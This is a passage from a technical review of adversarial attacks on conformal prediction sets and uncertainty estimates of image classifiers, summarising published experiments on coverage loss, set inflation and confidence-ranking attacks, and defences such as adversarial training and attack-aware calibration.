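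A strong enough attack usually still pushes the true label out of the APS prediction set. If the attack lowers the true label's probability to p, the labels ranked at or below it have probability at most p each, so with K labels, those ranked above it have a total probability of at least 1 − Kp. With ten labels and p = 0.001, the APS score is therefore at least 0.99. With 1,000 labels, the same p gives no useful lower bound. Even a score of 0.99 leaves the true label in the set if calibrating an overconfident network produced a threshold of 0.995.

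Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025) point out in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* that, because u is random, coverage of a given input is a probability. If the labels ranked above the true one total 0.80, the true label has 0.15 and the threshold is 0.90, the set contains the true label whenever u is at most 2/3. The attacker then tries to lower the probability that the set contains the true label, and the shares pushed out and pulled in become averages over u.

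Density scores are less closely related to cross-entropy. Suppose two equally common classes both have density 1 at some image, and an attack raises the wrong class's density to 9. The true label's probability p(y | x) falls from 0.5 to 0.1, but its density stays at 1, so its score doesn't change.

### Undefended networks at a nominal 90%

Gendler and colleagues ran the basic experiment on ordinary conformal prediction in 2022. They used ResNets trained on clean images, with 110 layers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 50 layers for ImageNet. They randomly split the held-out images into equal calibration and test sets, and attacked only the test set with ℓ2 PGD. The coverage figures are averages over 50 such splits. The accuracy figures come from the paper's supplement.

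| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | HPS coverage, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.125 | 89.94% | 26.70% | 27.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.125 | 71.03% | 12.19% | 29.24% |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 75.69% | 19.59% | 38.02% |

The same procedure reached its nominal 90% coverage on clean test images, so the attack lowered coverage by 52 to 63 percentage points. The perturbations are tiny. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, a perturbation of length 0.125 changes each value by about 0.002, just over half a step on the usual 256-level scale. For the larger ImageNet images, the corresponding change is about a sixth of a step.

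Returning several labels helped somewhat. Coverage under attack was about 17 points above accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 18 points above it on ImageNet, so the true label often stayed in the set even when it was no longer the top prediction. On CIFAR-10 the advantage was about half a point. The network's clean accuracy there already matched the nominal level, so calibration could reach that level with few second labels.

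Gendler and colleagues found that the average size of the prediction sets was similar on clean and attacked images. Monitoring set size, which needs no true labels, would therefore have given little warning that coverage had fallen by more than half.

For APS, they plot the coverage but don't give the numbers, and they say that the ordinary sets' coverage is far below the desired level with either score. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) also attacked both scores on CIFAR-10 in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*. They report that coverage fell to nearly zero at very small budgets when the network ran without added noise. Switching from HPS to APS is therefore not a defence, even though cross-entropy is in principle the wrong objective for attacking APS.

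### Accuracy under attack can be misleading

Networks with very different accuracy under attack can have similar coverage. Gendler and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with two other architectures, DenseNet and VGG. Under the same PGD attack, accuracy was 23.28% for DenseNet and 54.96% for VGG, compared with 26.70% for the ResNet. Coverage differed little between the three networks and was about 30% for VGG.

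VGG therefore got the top label right on about 55% of attacked images but had the true label in its set on only about 30%. On at least a quarter of the images, VGG ranked the true label first, but its probability still missed the cut-off. HPS includes a label only if its probability meets the cut-off, so when the top label misses it, every other label does too, and the set is empty.

This can happen because VGG's clean accuracy, 93.1%, is above the nominal 90%. Calibration then sets a cut-off so strict that even some correct top labels fail it on clean images. An attacker can therefore cause a failure by lowering the network's confidence in the correct label, without changing the top label. A standard robustness test counts changes of the top label, so it would miss all of these failures, though they are the safer kind. For the ResNets, the published coverage and accuracy don't show how many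 failures are of each kind.

The supplement also gives accuracies for networks trained on images with added Gaussian noise, which lost much less accuracy under attack. A CIFAR-10 ResNet trained with noise of standard deviation 0.0625 fell from 87.13% on clean images to 68.96% under attack, and one trained with noise of 0.25 fell from 75.19% to 65.18%. The ordinary ResNet was a few points more accurate on clean images but lost 63 points under attack. The comparison is inexact because Gendler and colleagues also added noise to the test images for the noise-trained networks and used a variant of PGD designed for smoothed classifiers. Coverage also stayed high, between 86.78% and 88.12% on the three datasets, when HPS scores were averaged over random noise and the threshold was still set on clean data.

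### Smaller budgets

Later papers often include ordinary conformal prediction as a baseline, and some of their figures look far less alarming. Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, attacked convolutional networks with PGD, again using clean calibration, HPS and a nominal 90%:

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Coverage, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.03 | 87.8% |
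| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 0.02 | 89.0% |
| TinyImageNet | ℓ2, 0.02 | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.001 | 87.2% |

TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The coverage figures are averages over 50 random splits of a fixed pool of images, so a loss of one point is stronger evidence than it would be in a single experiment. Because random splits are exchangeable, the average should be very close to 90% without an attack. The reported 95% margins are about 0.2 points, so even the CIFAR-100 loss looks real.

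The difference in attack budget is probably the main reason for the contrast with the 2022 results. Between the two CIFAR-10 experiments under ℓ2, the budget rises about fourfold, from 0.03 to 0.125, and the coverage loss rises from 2.2 points to 62.7. The networks also differ, so the budget may not explain the whole contrast. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's near-zero coverage fits the same pattern, since they note that the 0.02 budget is below the smallest they report.

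The loss can grow this fast because the probability of a confidently predicted label barely changes under a small attack, then drops sharply as the attack grows. Suppose a two-class network gives the true label a probability of 0.999, which corresponds to log-odds of 6.9. If an attack lowers the log-odds by 80 per unit of ℓ2 length, a budget of 0.03 brings them to 4.5, and the probability is still 0.989. A budget of 0.125 brings them to −3.1, and the probability falls to 0.043. Small budgets therefore affect coverage only for images already near the cut-off. Larger budgets also affect the many images that the network had classified with near certainty, which an estimate based on the probability's gradient at the clean image would miss.

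Jeary and colleagues also varied the attack budget on a fixed task, but their task was regression, where the prediction is an interval instead of a set of labels. Their networks predicted the total reward that simulated agents would collect in three games. They used FGSM attacks under the ℓ∞ norm, and the nominal level was again 90%.

| Game | Coverage, budget 0.01 | Coverage, budget 0.02 | Coverage, budget 0.04 | Mean interval length, 0.01 → 0.04 |
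|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 87.1% | 83.4% | 74.5% | 0.480 → 0.490 |
| Spread | 86.4% | 83.4% | 76.8% | 0.595 → 0.612 |
| Push | 89.1% | 87.5% | 84.1% | 0.643 → 0.652 |

Each doubling of the attack budget multiplied the loss of coverage by 1.8 to 2.8, much closer to the proportional growth that the first-order estimate suggests. The intervals hardly lengthened, so output size gave almost no sign of the attack, as with the image classifiers.

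### Is there a floor?

An attack experiment shows that coverage can fall at least as far as the measured value. Showing that it can't fall further requires a proof about the network. If no perturbation within the budget can raise a score by more than M, then every true label with a clean score of at most q − M stays in the prediction set under any such attack. Coverage is therefore at least F_clean(q − M).

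Gendler and colleagues stated a theorem for calculating a floor on coverage under attack from the calibration scores. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) generalised it in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*. Their baseline figure for ordinary conformal prediction under evasion is a floor calculated this way, so it cannot be compared with coverage measured under PGD. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, then found the same mistake in both results, which they describe as a form of overfitting. The conformal theorem applies to a level that the user fixes in advance, but here the level depends on the same calibration scores that the theorem is meant to cover. Massena and colleagues correct this by estimating the floor on fresh labelled examples and subtracting a margin for sampling error.

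The correction still needs a bound, M, on how much the scores can change. Gendler and colleagues note that M is generally unknown for modern deep networks, so the 27.27% coverage on CIFAR-10 has no proven lower bound.

### Why the theorem still holds

None of these results contradicts the conformal theorem, which still holds for the clean version of each test image but does not apply to the attacked version's score.

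Attacked scores often fail the informal test for exchangeability. An observer who saw 500 clean scores and one attacked score could often pick out the attacked one because it would be unusually high. Exchangeability can also fail without a norm-bounded perturbation. Hu and Su found that misleading context cut language models' coverage from 90% to 74%.

The experiments attack every test input, but a deployed system may never face that. If an attacker perturbs 1% of the inputs and the CIFAR-10 figures apply, overall coverage is 0.99 × 90% + 0.01 × 27.27%, or 89.4%. Even with 1,000 calibration examples, chance variation is usually larger than this drop from 90%, so an audit of average coverage would probably not reveal that the sets omitted the true label for nearly three quarters of the attacked inputs.

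## Can an attack manipulate the uncertainty itself rather than the predicted label?

An attack on a cautious classifier can leave the top label unchanged and distort the set size or confidence figure that people use to decide how far to trust that label. The attacker may want prediction sets so large that they rule out almost nothing. The attacker may also want to make the classifier look sure when it is wrong, so that nobody checks the answer, or unsure when it is right, so that someone has to check it.

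### Inflating the prediction set

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (Bao, Dang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on the size of the prediction set called OPSA, for "optimal size attack". It works on logits, the raw outputs that a network converts to probabilities. A larger logit f_k(x) means label k fits input x better, and the set contains every label whose logit reaches a cut-off.

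The obvious plan is to count the labels above the cut-off and push that number up. But the cut-off depends on the nominal level, which the attacker may not know, and a count moves in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient. OPSA avoids both problems by looking for the perturbation δ within the budget that maximises

Σ_k σ((f_k(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ)) / T)

where y is the true label, σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and T is a temperature that controls how steeply it rises. When T is small, a label adds nearly 1 to the sum if its logit is above the true label's and nearly 0 if it is below. The sum is then roughly the number of labels that outrank the true one, plus a constant ½ from the true label itself.

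An attacker who makes wrong labels outrank the true one does not need to know α, because any cut-off low enough to admit the true label also admits every label with a larger logit. If four wrong labels outrank the true one, any set that contains the true label has at least five members, whatever α the defender chose.

The search works like PGD, with this sum in place of the loss. It starts from a random perturbation within the budget and runs for ten steps in the main tests. Bao and colleagues use the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step lengths, and keep all pixel values between 0 and 1.

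OPSA and ordinary PGD can rank perturbations differently. Suppose one perturbation of a cat photograph gives logits of 1 for cat, 5 for dog and 0 for fox, and another gives 1, 2 and 1.5. The cross-entropy loss is 4.02 for the first and 1.68 for the second, so PGD ranks the first higher, in which a single wrong label is far ahead. With T = 1, the value used in the tests, OPSA's sum is 1.75 for the first and 1.85 for the second. OPSA therefore ranks the second higher, with which any set that contains "cat" must contain all three labels.

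### Set sizes on CIFAR-10

Bao and colleagues tested OPSA on ResNet34 networks that had undergone adversarial training, meaning they were trained on attacked images. Two of the training methods were TRADES, which balances clean accuracy against agreement between the outputs for clean and attacked images, and MART, which emphasizes misclassified examples. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255 and the nominal level was 90%. They used a fifth of the CIFAR-10 test images for calibration and the rest for testing, and each attack perturbed both sets.

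| Attack | Mean set size, TRADES | Mean set size, MART | Accuracy, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.51 | 1.29 | 77.84% |
| FGSM | 3.59 | 4.61 | 54.81% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 3.97 | 5.19 | 50.75% |
| Square | 2.16 | 3.10 | 54.54% |
| AutoAttack | 2.66 | 3.95 | 48.70% |
| OPSA | 4.02 | 5.40 | 51.58% |

OPSA produced the largest sets for both networks, raising the mean set size from 1.51 to 4.02 labels on one and from 1.29 to 5.40 on the other, out of ten possible labels. But its lead over PGD was small. On the TRADES network, PGD produced 98% of the increase that OPSA did, even though it doesn't target set size.

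Coverage stayed between 89% and 91% throughout, but this experiment could not have detected a loss of coverage. Perturbing the calibration images in the same way as the test images keeps the two sets exchangeable, so the conformal theorem guarantees coverage near 90% however strong the attack is.

The attack lowers the true labels' logits in the calibration set, so the defender's threshold drops and more labels enter the prediction set. The growth in set size from 1.51 to 4.02 is therefore partly due to calibrating the threshold on attacked data. When Gendler and colleagues kept a threshold calibrated on clean data and ran PGD, mean set size hardly changed, but coverage collapsed.

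With the HPS score, a threshold q calibrated on clean images limits the set size. Each label in the set needs a probability of at least 1 − q, and the probabilities add up to 1, so the set can hold at most 1/(1 − q) labels. At a threshold of 0.60, no attack can make the set larger than two labels. Calibrating on attacked images raises q and therefore the limit. Sets defined on logits have no such limit, because logits don't have to add up to a fixed total.

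AutoAttack reduced the TRADES network's accuracy more than any other attack in the table, to 48.70%, yet it produced much smaller sets than PGD, 2.66 labels against 3.97. The likely reason is that the standard AutoAttack code returns an image unchanged if the network already misclassifies it or if every attack in the collection fails. On the TRADES network, it would then have altered only about 29% of the images, the ones it turned from right to wrong, while PGD perturbs every image. The results for another network, trained on PGD images, fit this explanation. AutoAttack lowered its accuracy by only seven points, and its mean set size was 4.16, compared with 4.15 on clean images. An evaluator who picks the attack that lowers accuracy most can therefore badly underestimate how large the sets may become.

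### Training against the size attack

Bao and colleagues also built a defence, OPSA-AT, which trains a network on images perturbed by OPSA. Each training batch is split into two parts, and the first sets the cut-off at the exact quantile that conformal calibration would use. OPSA perturbs the second part, and the network is trained to keep the true label above the cut-off and as many wrong labels as possible below it.

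On CIFAR-10, the resulting network had a mean set size of 1.24 on clean images, 3.11 under OPSA and 3.24 under PGD. TRADES and MART gave larger sets in all three cases. PGD now produces larger sets than OPSA, so training against one attack has left a different attack as the more damaging one. Qian and Xing offer a theoretical justification for the smaller sets that adversarial training produces.

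OPSA-AT's advantage is less consistent on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, TRADES gave smaller sets than OPSA-AT under ten-step PGD (32.05 labels against 33.85). TRADES also gave smaller sets on clean images from mini-ImageNet, another reduced version of ImageNet, averaging 10.91 labels against 17.02. Under the OPSA attack, however, TRADES averaged 44.12 labels on mini-ImageNet and OPSA-AT 27.55. OPSA-AT is also slow to train, taking 1,642 seconds for a hundred batches of CIFAR-10, about five times as long as TRADES.

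The competing networks may also have been weaker than they needed to be. The PGD-trained one classified only 48.48% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, got 85.11% from standard adversarial training at the same budget. Their network, a WideResNet, was larger, but that seems unlikely to explain a 37-point gap. An undertrained network produces large prediction sets for reasons unrelated to any attack, so the comparison probably overstates OPSA-AT's advantage.

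### Making the classifier look sure

A user who gets a large set of labels can at least see that something is unclear. An over-confidence attack removes that warning. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) defined it in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* as a search for the perturbation within the budget that minimises the classifier's uncertainty measure. An under-confidence attack maximises the same measure. Neither attack requires the attacker to know the true label.

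They tested only the over-confidence attack, mostly against methods that obtain several predictions for one input and treat disagreement as uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout runs the input through the same network many times, switching off random parts each time. A deep ensemble uses several networks trained from different random starting points, and they used five. One version of the attack directly minimised the variance of the predictions. The other version, the stabilising attack, raised the average probability of the label that was already most probable.

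The stabilising attack was the more effective of the two. With 150 PGD steps on CIFAR-10, it lowered both the variance and the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the labels, without reducing accuracy. The label stays the same because the attack pushes the image away from the decision boundary. Causing a wrong label as well is harder, because the attack must first move the image across the boundary, where uncertainty is high, before it can make the classifier look sure of the new label.

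Ledda and colleagues also mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks had not been trained on. A useful uncertainty measure would reject the unfamiliar images first, and on clean inputs all the methods did this reasonably well. As the maximum perturbation to the unfamiliar images grew towards 8/255, the methods began to reject the familiar ones first.

Ordinary attacks can also reduce a classifier's uncertainty without aiming to. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) studies CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text. The paper reports that attacked images had lower entropy than clean ones on most of 16 datasets, and that PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack all reduced entropy. In these tests, the model appeared more certain of its wrong answers than it had been of its right ones.

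### Reversing the order of confidence

Raising confidence everywhere has a limited effect on a user who compares answers with each other, because the right ones look surer too. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, therefore attacked the ranking. Their method, ACE ("attack on confidence estimation"), makes right answers look doubtful and wrong answers look certain, and never changes a label:

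1. Compute the gradient of the confidence in the predicted label, and keep only its signs, as FGSM does.
2. If the prediction is right, take a step that lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, take a step that raises it.
3. If the step changes the label, halve its size and try again, up to 15 times. If the label still changes, leave the image alone.

They measured the damage with AURC, the error rate among answered inputs averaged over every possible answer rate. AURC is low when the classifier's mistakes are concentrated among its least confident answers. If a share e of all answers is wrong, AURC is highest when every wrong answer has higher confidence than every right one, and its value is then e(1 + ln(1/e)). The table compares this maximum with the white-box results on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

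| Network | Accuracy, clean and attacked | Mean error, clean | Budget 0.0005 | Budget 0.005 | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.01% | 7.0% | 26.9% | 55.5% | 58.2% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.67% | 6.9% | 29.2% | 55.3% | 55.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.85% | 9.0% | 37.7% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| VGG16 | 73.48% | 8.1% | 36.2% | 57.2% | 61.7% |

At the larger budget, the attack almost completely reversed the confidence ranking. Nearly all of EfficientNetB0's 20% most confident answers were wrong, even though its overall accuracy hadn't changed.

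The budgets are very small. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.005 is a little over one step on the usual 256-level scale, and the attack used only about half of that budget on average. A budget of 0.0005 is about an eighth of a step. Rounding would erase a change that small in an ordinary 8-bit image file, so the 0.005 column is more realistic for an attacker who has to submit one.

ACE also works without access to the target's weights. Galil and El-Yaniv computed the gradients on ten substitute ResNet50 networks and used only the target's predicted labels. With a budget of 0.05, the mean error of EfficientNetB0 rose to 30.1%. The white-box attack did a little over twice as much damage with a tenth of that budget (0.005).

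ACE also works against SelectiveNet, an architecture with a separate output that learns when to abstain. With a VGG16 backbone, SelectiveNet answered 77.8% of CIFAR-10 images and got 0.67% of those answers wrong. Under ACE, the error rose to 7.72% when the attack targeted the abstaining output and to 8.29% when it targeted the ordinary class probabilities. The network misclassifies 6.46% of all images. If it answered all of those images, the error would be 6.46/77.8, or 8.30%, so the attack on the class probabilities got practically all of the mistakes accepted. This calculation assumes that the network still answers 77.8% of images, which implies moving the threshold after the attack. With a fixed threshold, the classifier would also refuse some images it gets right.

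The attacker needs the true labels, or a good guess at them, to know whether to raise or lower the model's confidence on each image. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using another accurate model's predictions in place of the true labels.

Galil and El-Yaniv's results on deep ensembles appear to conflict with those of Ledda and colleagues. Galil and El-Yaniv found that ensembles were more resilient than a single network, and that resilience increased with ensemble size. Ledda and colleagues found ensembles the least robust of the methods they compared, since an attack with a budget of 8/255 reduced their variance to about 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻⁴ for networks trained with dropout.

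The attack budgets probably explain part of the difference. At 0.0005, ACE raised the mean error to 26.9% for one ResNet50 but only 13.4% for an ensemble of ten. At 0.005, the figures were 55.5% and 51.1%, so the ensemble had lost most of its advantage, and 8/255 is about six times larger than that. The two measures also differ. Low variance on every image would not harm a user who only compares images, as long as wrong answers still had slightly more variance than right ones.

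### Forcing doubt about right answers

One half of ACE's method lowers confidence in correct answers. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) studies that half separately. Its under-confidence attack minimises the gap between the probabilities of the top two labels without changing the top label. The attack has a black-box version based on Square and a white-box version based on PGD.

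The black-box version reduced average confidence from 91.6% to 46.5% against a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100. On German traffic signs, which the network classified with 97.2% accuracy, confidence fell from 98.0% to 59.1%. In both cases, anyone who required 80% confidence before acting would have had to reject a large share of correct answers. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) extends both directions of attack to graph neural networks, which classify items by their links to other items.

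It is easier for an attack to lower a classifier's confidence than to raise it. Obadinma and colleagues took CIFAR-100 images that the models classified with about 90% confidence and counted the queries needed to lower or raise that confidence by ten points. For the ResNet, lowering it took 8.5 queries on average and raising it took 36.5. For a vision transformer, another common type of image network, the figures were 20 and 884. The probability scale explains at least some of this difference, because going from 90% to 80% changes the log-odds by 0.8, while going from 90% to 99% changes them by 2.4.

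These attacks are also harder to detect than attacks on the label. On CIFAR-100, three detectors scored 90.1, 99.8 and 100 at separating ordinary Square attacks from clean images, on a scale where 50 is guessing. Against the under-confidence version, they scored 54.2, 90.2 and 70.5. The second detector still worked fairly well, but a defender would need to have chosen that one.

An attack that makes a classifier less confident can enlarge its prediction set or empty it, depending on the threshold. With HPS, the runner-up joins the set if its probability rises above the threshold, and the set is empty if the top label's probability falls below it. The second outcome was common with Gendler and colleagues' VGG network.

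### Does adversarial training protect the uncertainty?

Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE on an EfficientNetB0 trained with AdvProp, a method that uses adversarial examples to improve ordinary accuracy. At a budget of 0.0005, the network's mean error rose to 14.5%, half that of the standard network. At 0.005, it reached 57.0%, slightly higher than the standard network's. They concluded that such training gives no significant protection, and suggested that it prepares a network for larger perturbations than ACE needs.

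Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) were more hopeful in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*. They start with two classes and an input whose true probability of belonging to the first is z. Ordinary training pushes the network's output towards z, while adversarial training pushes it towards z − β(2z − 1), where β measures how far an attacker can shift the output. With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, that is 0.74. The network ends up less confident than it should be, so an over-confidence attack has to raise its confidence by more. An under-confidence attack has to move the image close to the decision boundary, which adversarial training is designed to prevent.

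To test this, they ran attacks in both directions on 23 publicly available robust networks, using 8,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they measured the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that the attacks reached. Excluding one network whose result they considered unreliable, the average difference on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 across the networks. With ten labels, entropy can't exceed 2.30.

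The comparison includes no undefended network, so although those ranges look modest, it doesn't show how much of the stability comes from adversarial training. A narrow range also doesn't always mean that the uncertainty is useful. The network with the narrowest reliable range was only thirteenth of fifteen in robust accuracy, and its confidence on clean images was already about 39 points below its accuracy. An attack can't raise uncertainty much when it is already high for nearly every image. The network with the widest range was eighth in robust accuracy. When the attack disguised images from unfamiliar classes, that network became worse than chance at distinguishing them from images of familiar classes.

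*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) reports that, under an attack aimed at entropy, an adversarially trained model was less accurate than an undefended one at every perturbation strength.

Sournac and colleagues compared six existing adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 and found that better accuracy under attack doesn't reliably bring a better ranking of right and wrong answers. Under AutoAttack, three of the stronger methods could answer only 26%, 23% and 18% of the images while keeping their error rate to 5%. Sournac and colleagues' own method trains the network against perturbations chosen to distort its uncertainty, and it improved on the earlier methods in both accuracy and ranking. But when they replaced those perturbations with ordinary cross-entropy ones, the ranking was slightly better still and accuracy was almost the same. All their tests use attacks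 on the label, so they don't show how well the method would withstand ACE.

### Who bears the cost

Large sets and needless refusals both move work from the classifier to people. In the test on the MART-trained network, sets contained an average of 0.40 wrong labels on clean images and 4.50 under OPSA (mean set size minus coverage). If the ten labels were diagnoses, a doctor would have a wrong one to rule out in fewer than half the cases without the attack, and four or five in a typical case with it.

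Ledda and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses a model's uncertainty to decide whether a patient's data are sufficient for a diagnosis. An attacker who raises the uncertainty of every case can overload the hospital with unnecessary further tests. Patients whose data the attacker didn't alter would suffer too. Suppose specialists can review 150 scans a day, the classifier normally refers 100 of 1,000 to them, and an attacker forces another 100 referrals, so 50 scans have to wait. If specialists review the scans in random order, about half of those 50 will be ones that needed a specialist anyway. The hospital could clear the queue by accepting less certain answers from the classifier, but then some of its mistakes would go unchecked.

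The loan company in Galil and El-Yaniv's example lends only to the applicants its model is most confident will repay. An attacker who wants to bankrupt the company could use their attack, ACE, to raise the model's confidence in applicants who will default. The model's accuracy would not drop, so monitoring it would not reveal the attack. ACE would also lower the model's confidence in reliable applicants, so the company would reject some it would otherwise have lent to.

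These are arguments from plausible cases, and none of the experiments showed reviewers attacked outputs. The closest evidence comes from user studies cited by Obadinma and colleagues, which didn't involve attackers. In those studies, people relied more on a model when it showed high confidence, and a few confident mistakes damaged both their trust and their performance.

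## Does calibrating on attacked inputs restore coverage?

The thresholds that failed under attack were calculated from clean examples. A defender who knows which attack to expect can instead run it on the calibration set and calculate the threshold from the resulting scores, which makes the classifier attack-calibrated. As in the tests of OPSA, each prediction set then contains more labels, but the full conformal guarantee holds again against that same attack.

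### Why matched perturbations work

Write the attack as a procedure A that takes an input x, its true label y and some random numbers r, and returns a perturbed input. PGD fits this description, since it uses the label to compute the loss and often starts from a random point. The defender applies A to each of the n calibration examples, and the attacker applies it to the test example. All n+1 scores then have the form

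s(A(x, y, r), y)

with the same s and the same A. If the clean examples are exchangeable and each gets its own independent random numbers, reordering them doesn't change the joint distribution of these scores. The true label's score S is again equally likely to hold any of the n+1 ranks, and the rest of the proof goes through as before.

The perturbation doesn't have to be random or weak. A may use the network's weights, because the network was trained on separate data, and the true label, which the defender has for every calibration example. But A has to treat each example separately, and it can't use the threshold, because the defender can't compute that until they have the calibration scores.

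The step about ranks fails if the attacker uses a procedure other than A. If that procedure raises scores further than A does, S tends to rank near the top. The guarantee can also fail when the attacker uses the same perturbations as the defender but can choose among them. Suppose the defender adds one random perturbation to each calibration example and sets the threshold for 95% coverage, while the attacker tries 20 perturbations and keeps the one with the highest score. If the score depended only on the perturbation, the set would contain the true label only when all 20 scores were at or below the threshold, which has probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Coverage would stay at 95% if the score depended only on the input. In real classifiers the score depends on both, so coverage falls somewhere between these two figures.

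Zhenpeng Li, in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, bounds the loss by the total variation distance between the calibration scores' distribution and the attacked score's distribution. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of values. If it is at most δ, then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − δ.

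The proof fixes the calibration set, so q is a constant. By definition, the probability that a score is at most q differs by at most δ between the defender's procedure and the attacker's. Averaged over calibration sets, this probability is at least 1 − α under the defender's procedure.

The bound allows perturbations that depend on the input, but it requires the attacked example to be independent of the calibration set, so it doesn't cover an attacker who uses the threshold. It is hard to apply because δ depends on the attack procedure, which the defender doesn't know. If coverage falls from a nominal 95% to 76%, δ must be at least 0.19, but coverage that stays at 95% doesn't show that δ is small. The bound can also be very loose. Suppose calibration scores take only the values 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, and the attack adds 0.001 to each score. The clean and attacked scores then have no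 values in common, so δ is 1, but the only true labels that drop out are those whose scores were exactly at the threshold.

### The price in set size

Calibrating on attacked inputs restores coverage by including more labels in the prediction sets, and on an undefended network the sets may have to include nearly all of them. In *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) attacked both calibration and test images with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They used the APS score at a nominal coverage of 90%, put a fifth of each dataset's held-out images into the calibration set, and averaged the results over 15 runs.

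Networks trained only on clean images kept good coverage under 100-step PGD, but their sets averaged nearly all 10 labels on CIFAR-10 and nearly all 100 on CIFAR-100. On clean images, the sets averaged 1.03 and 2.39 labels. The attack had pushed the true label so far down the ranking that a set needed almost every label to contain the true one 90% of the time.

Adversarial training made the sets usable. The table gives mean set sizes for standard adversarial training on PGD images and for TRADES and MART. Caltech-256 contains photographs of objects, and CUB-200 contains photographs of birds.

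| Dataset (number of labels) | Standard, under PGD | Standard, under AutoAttack | TRADES, under AutoAttack | MART, under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 3.10 | 2.54 | 2.49 | 3.07 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 23.79 | 14.29 | 12.22 | 15.26 |
| Caltech-256 (257) | 43.20 | 23.73 | 22.82 | 28.89 |
| CUB-200 (200) | 37.37 | 17.75 | 22.29 | 25.01 |

Under the same PGD attack, adversarial training cut the CIFAR-100 sets from nearly 100 labels to about 24. Liu and colleagues conclude that TRADES and MART, which aim to improve accuracy under attack, often enlarge the sets. MART did so on all four datasets. TRADES produced larger sets than standard training on all four datasets under PGD, but only on the bird photographs under AutoAttack.

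Coverage under AutoAttack was unexpectedly high for standard adversarial training, between 91.9% and 94.4% against a 90% target. Exchangeability can't explain this, because without ties the expected excess is at most 1/(n+1) for n calibration images, or about 0.05 percentage points for the 2,000 used with CIFAR. The APS implementation may never return an empty set, so it puts back the top label for images that the network classifies confidently, many of which AutoAttack leaves unchanged. Alternatively, the threshold may have been set on PGD images and reused for AutoAttack. Either way, the AutoAttack sets are probably somewhat larger than 90% coverage required.

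### Training for smaller sets

Liu and colleagues' own method, uncertainty-reducing adversarial training (AT-UR), changes the training loss in two ways, separately or together. Entropy minimisation adds 0.3 times the entropy of the network's output to the loss, so that the network learns to concentrate its probability on fewer labels. Beta weighting gives each training example a weight that depends on the rank of its true label:

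weight = 1 + Beta density of (rank ÷ number of labels)

Ranks start at 0, so an example that the network already gets right has weight 1. With the parameters 1.1 and 5, the weight peaks when the true label is in about third place out of 100, then falls back towards 1. The idea is that moving a true label from fifth place to second allows smaller sets, even though accuracy doesn't change. Training probably can't help an example whose true label ranks 80th.

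Compared with standard adversarial training, the best variant reduced the average set size under AutoAttack from 14.29 labels to 11.61 on CIFAR-100 and from 23.73 to 18.54 on Caltech-256. The reductions were smaller on the bird dataset (17.75 to 16.47) and on CIFAR-10 (2.54 to 2.45). The variants also gave smaller sets under an attack that maximises entropy, though on CIFAR-100 the best of them removed only two labels out of 24.

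Accuracy fell a little in most cases. With standard adversarial training, AT-UR lowered it by less than one point on clean images and by up to 3.5 points under PGD. Entropy minimisation combined with TRADES reduced set size the most, from 22.82 labels to 15.03 on Caltech-256, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 69.6% to 57.2%.

Liu and colleagues also state a theorem that the Beta-weighted loss is an upper bound on the expected set size. However, their proof drops an additive constant of K(1 − α), where K is the number of labels, on the grounds that training can't change it. For CIFAR-100 the constant is 90 labels, so the theorem gives almost no information about how large the sets will be, and the support for AT-UR comes from the experiments.

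### When the attack is stronger or weaker than expected

A defender who guesses the kind of attack correctly may still get its strength wrong. Qian and Xing calibrated vision transformers on FGSM images at one budget and tested them on FGSM images at others, using the HPS score and a nominal 90%. Here are their CIFAR-10 results for calibration at 8/255:

| Training budget | Coverage, test budget 2/255 | Coverage, test budget 8/255 | Coverage, test budget 14/255 | Mean set size, test budget 8/255 |
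|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean training) | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 7.97 |
| 4/255 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 4.38 |
| 8/255 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.71 |
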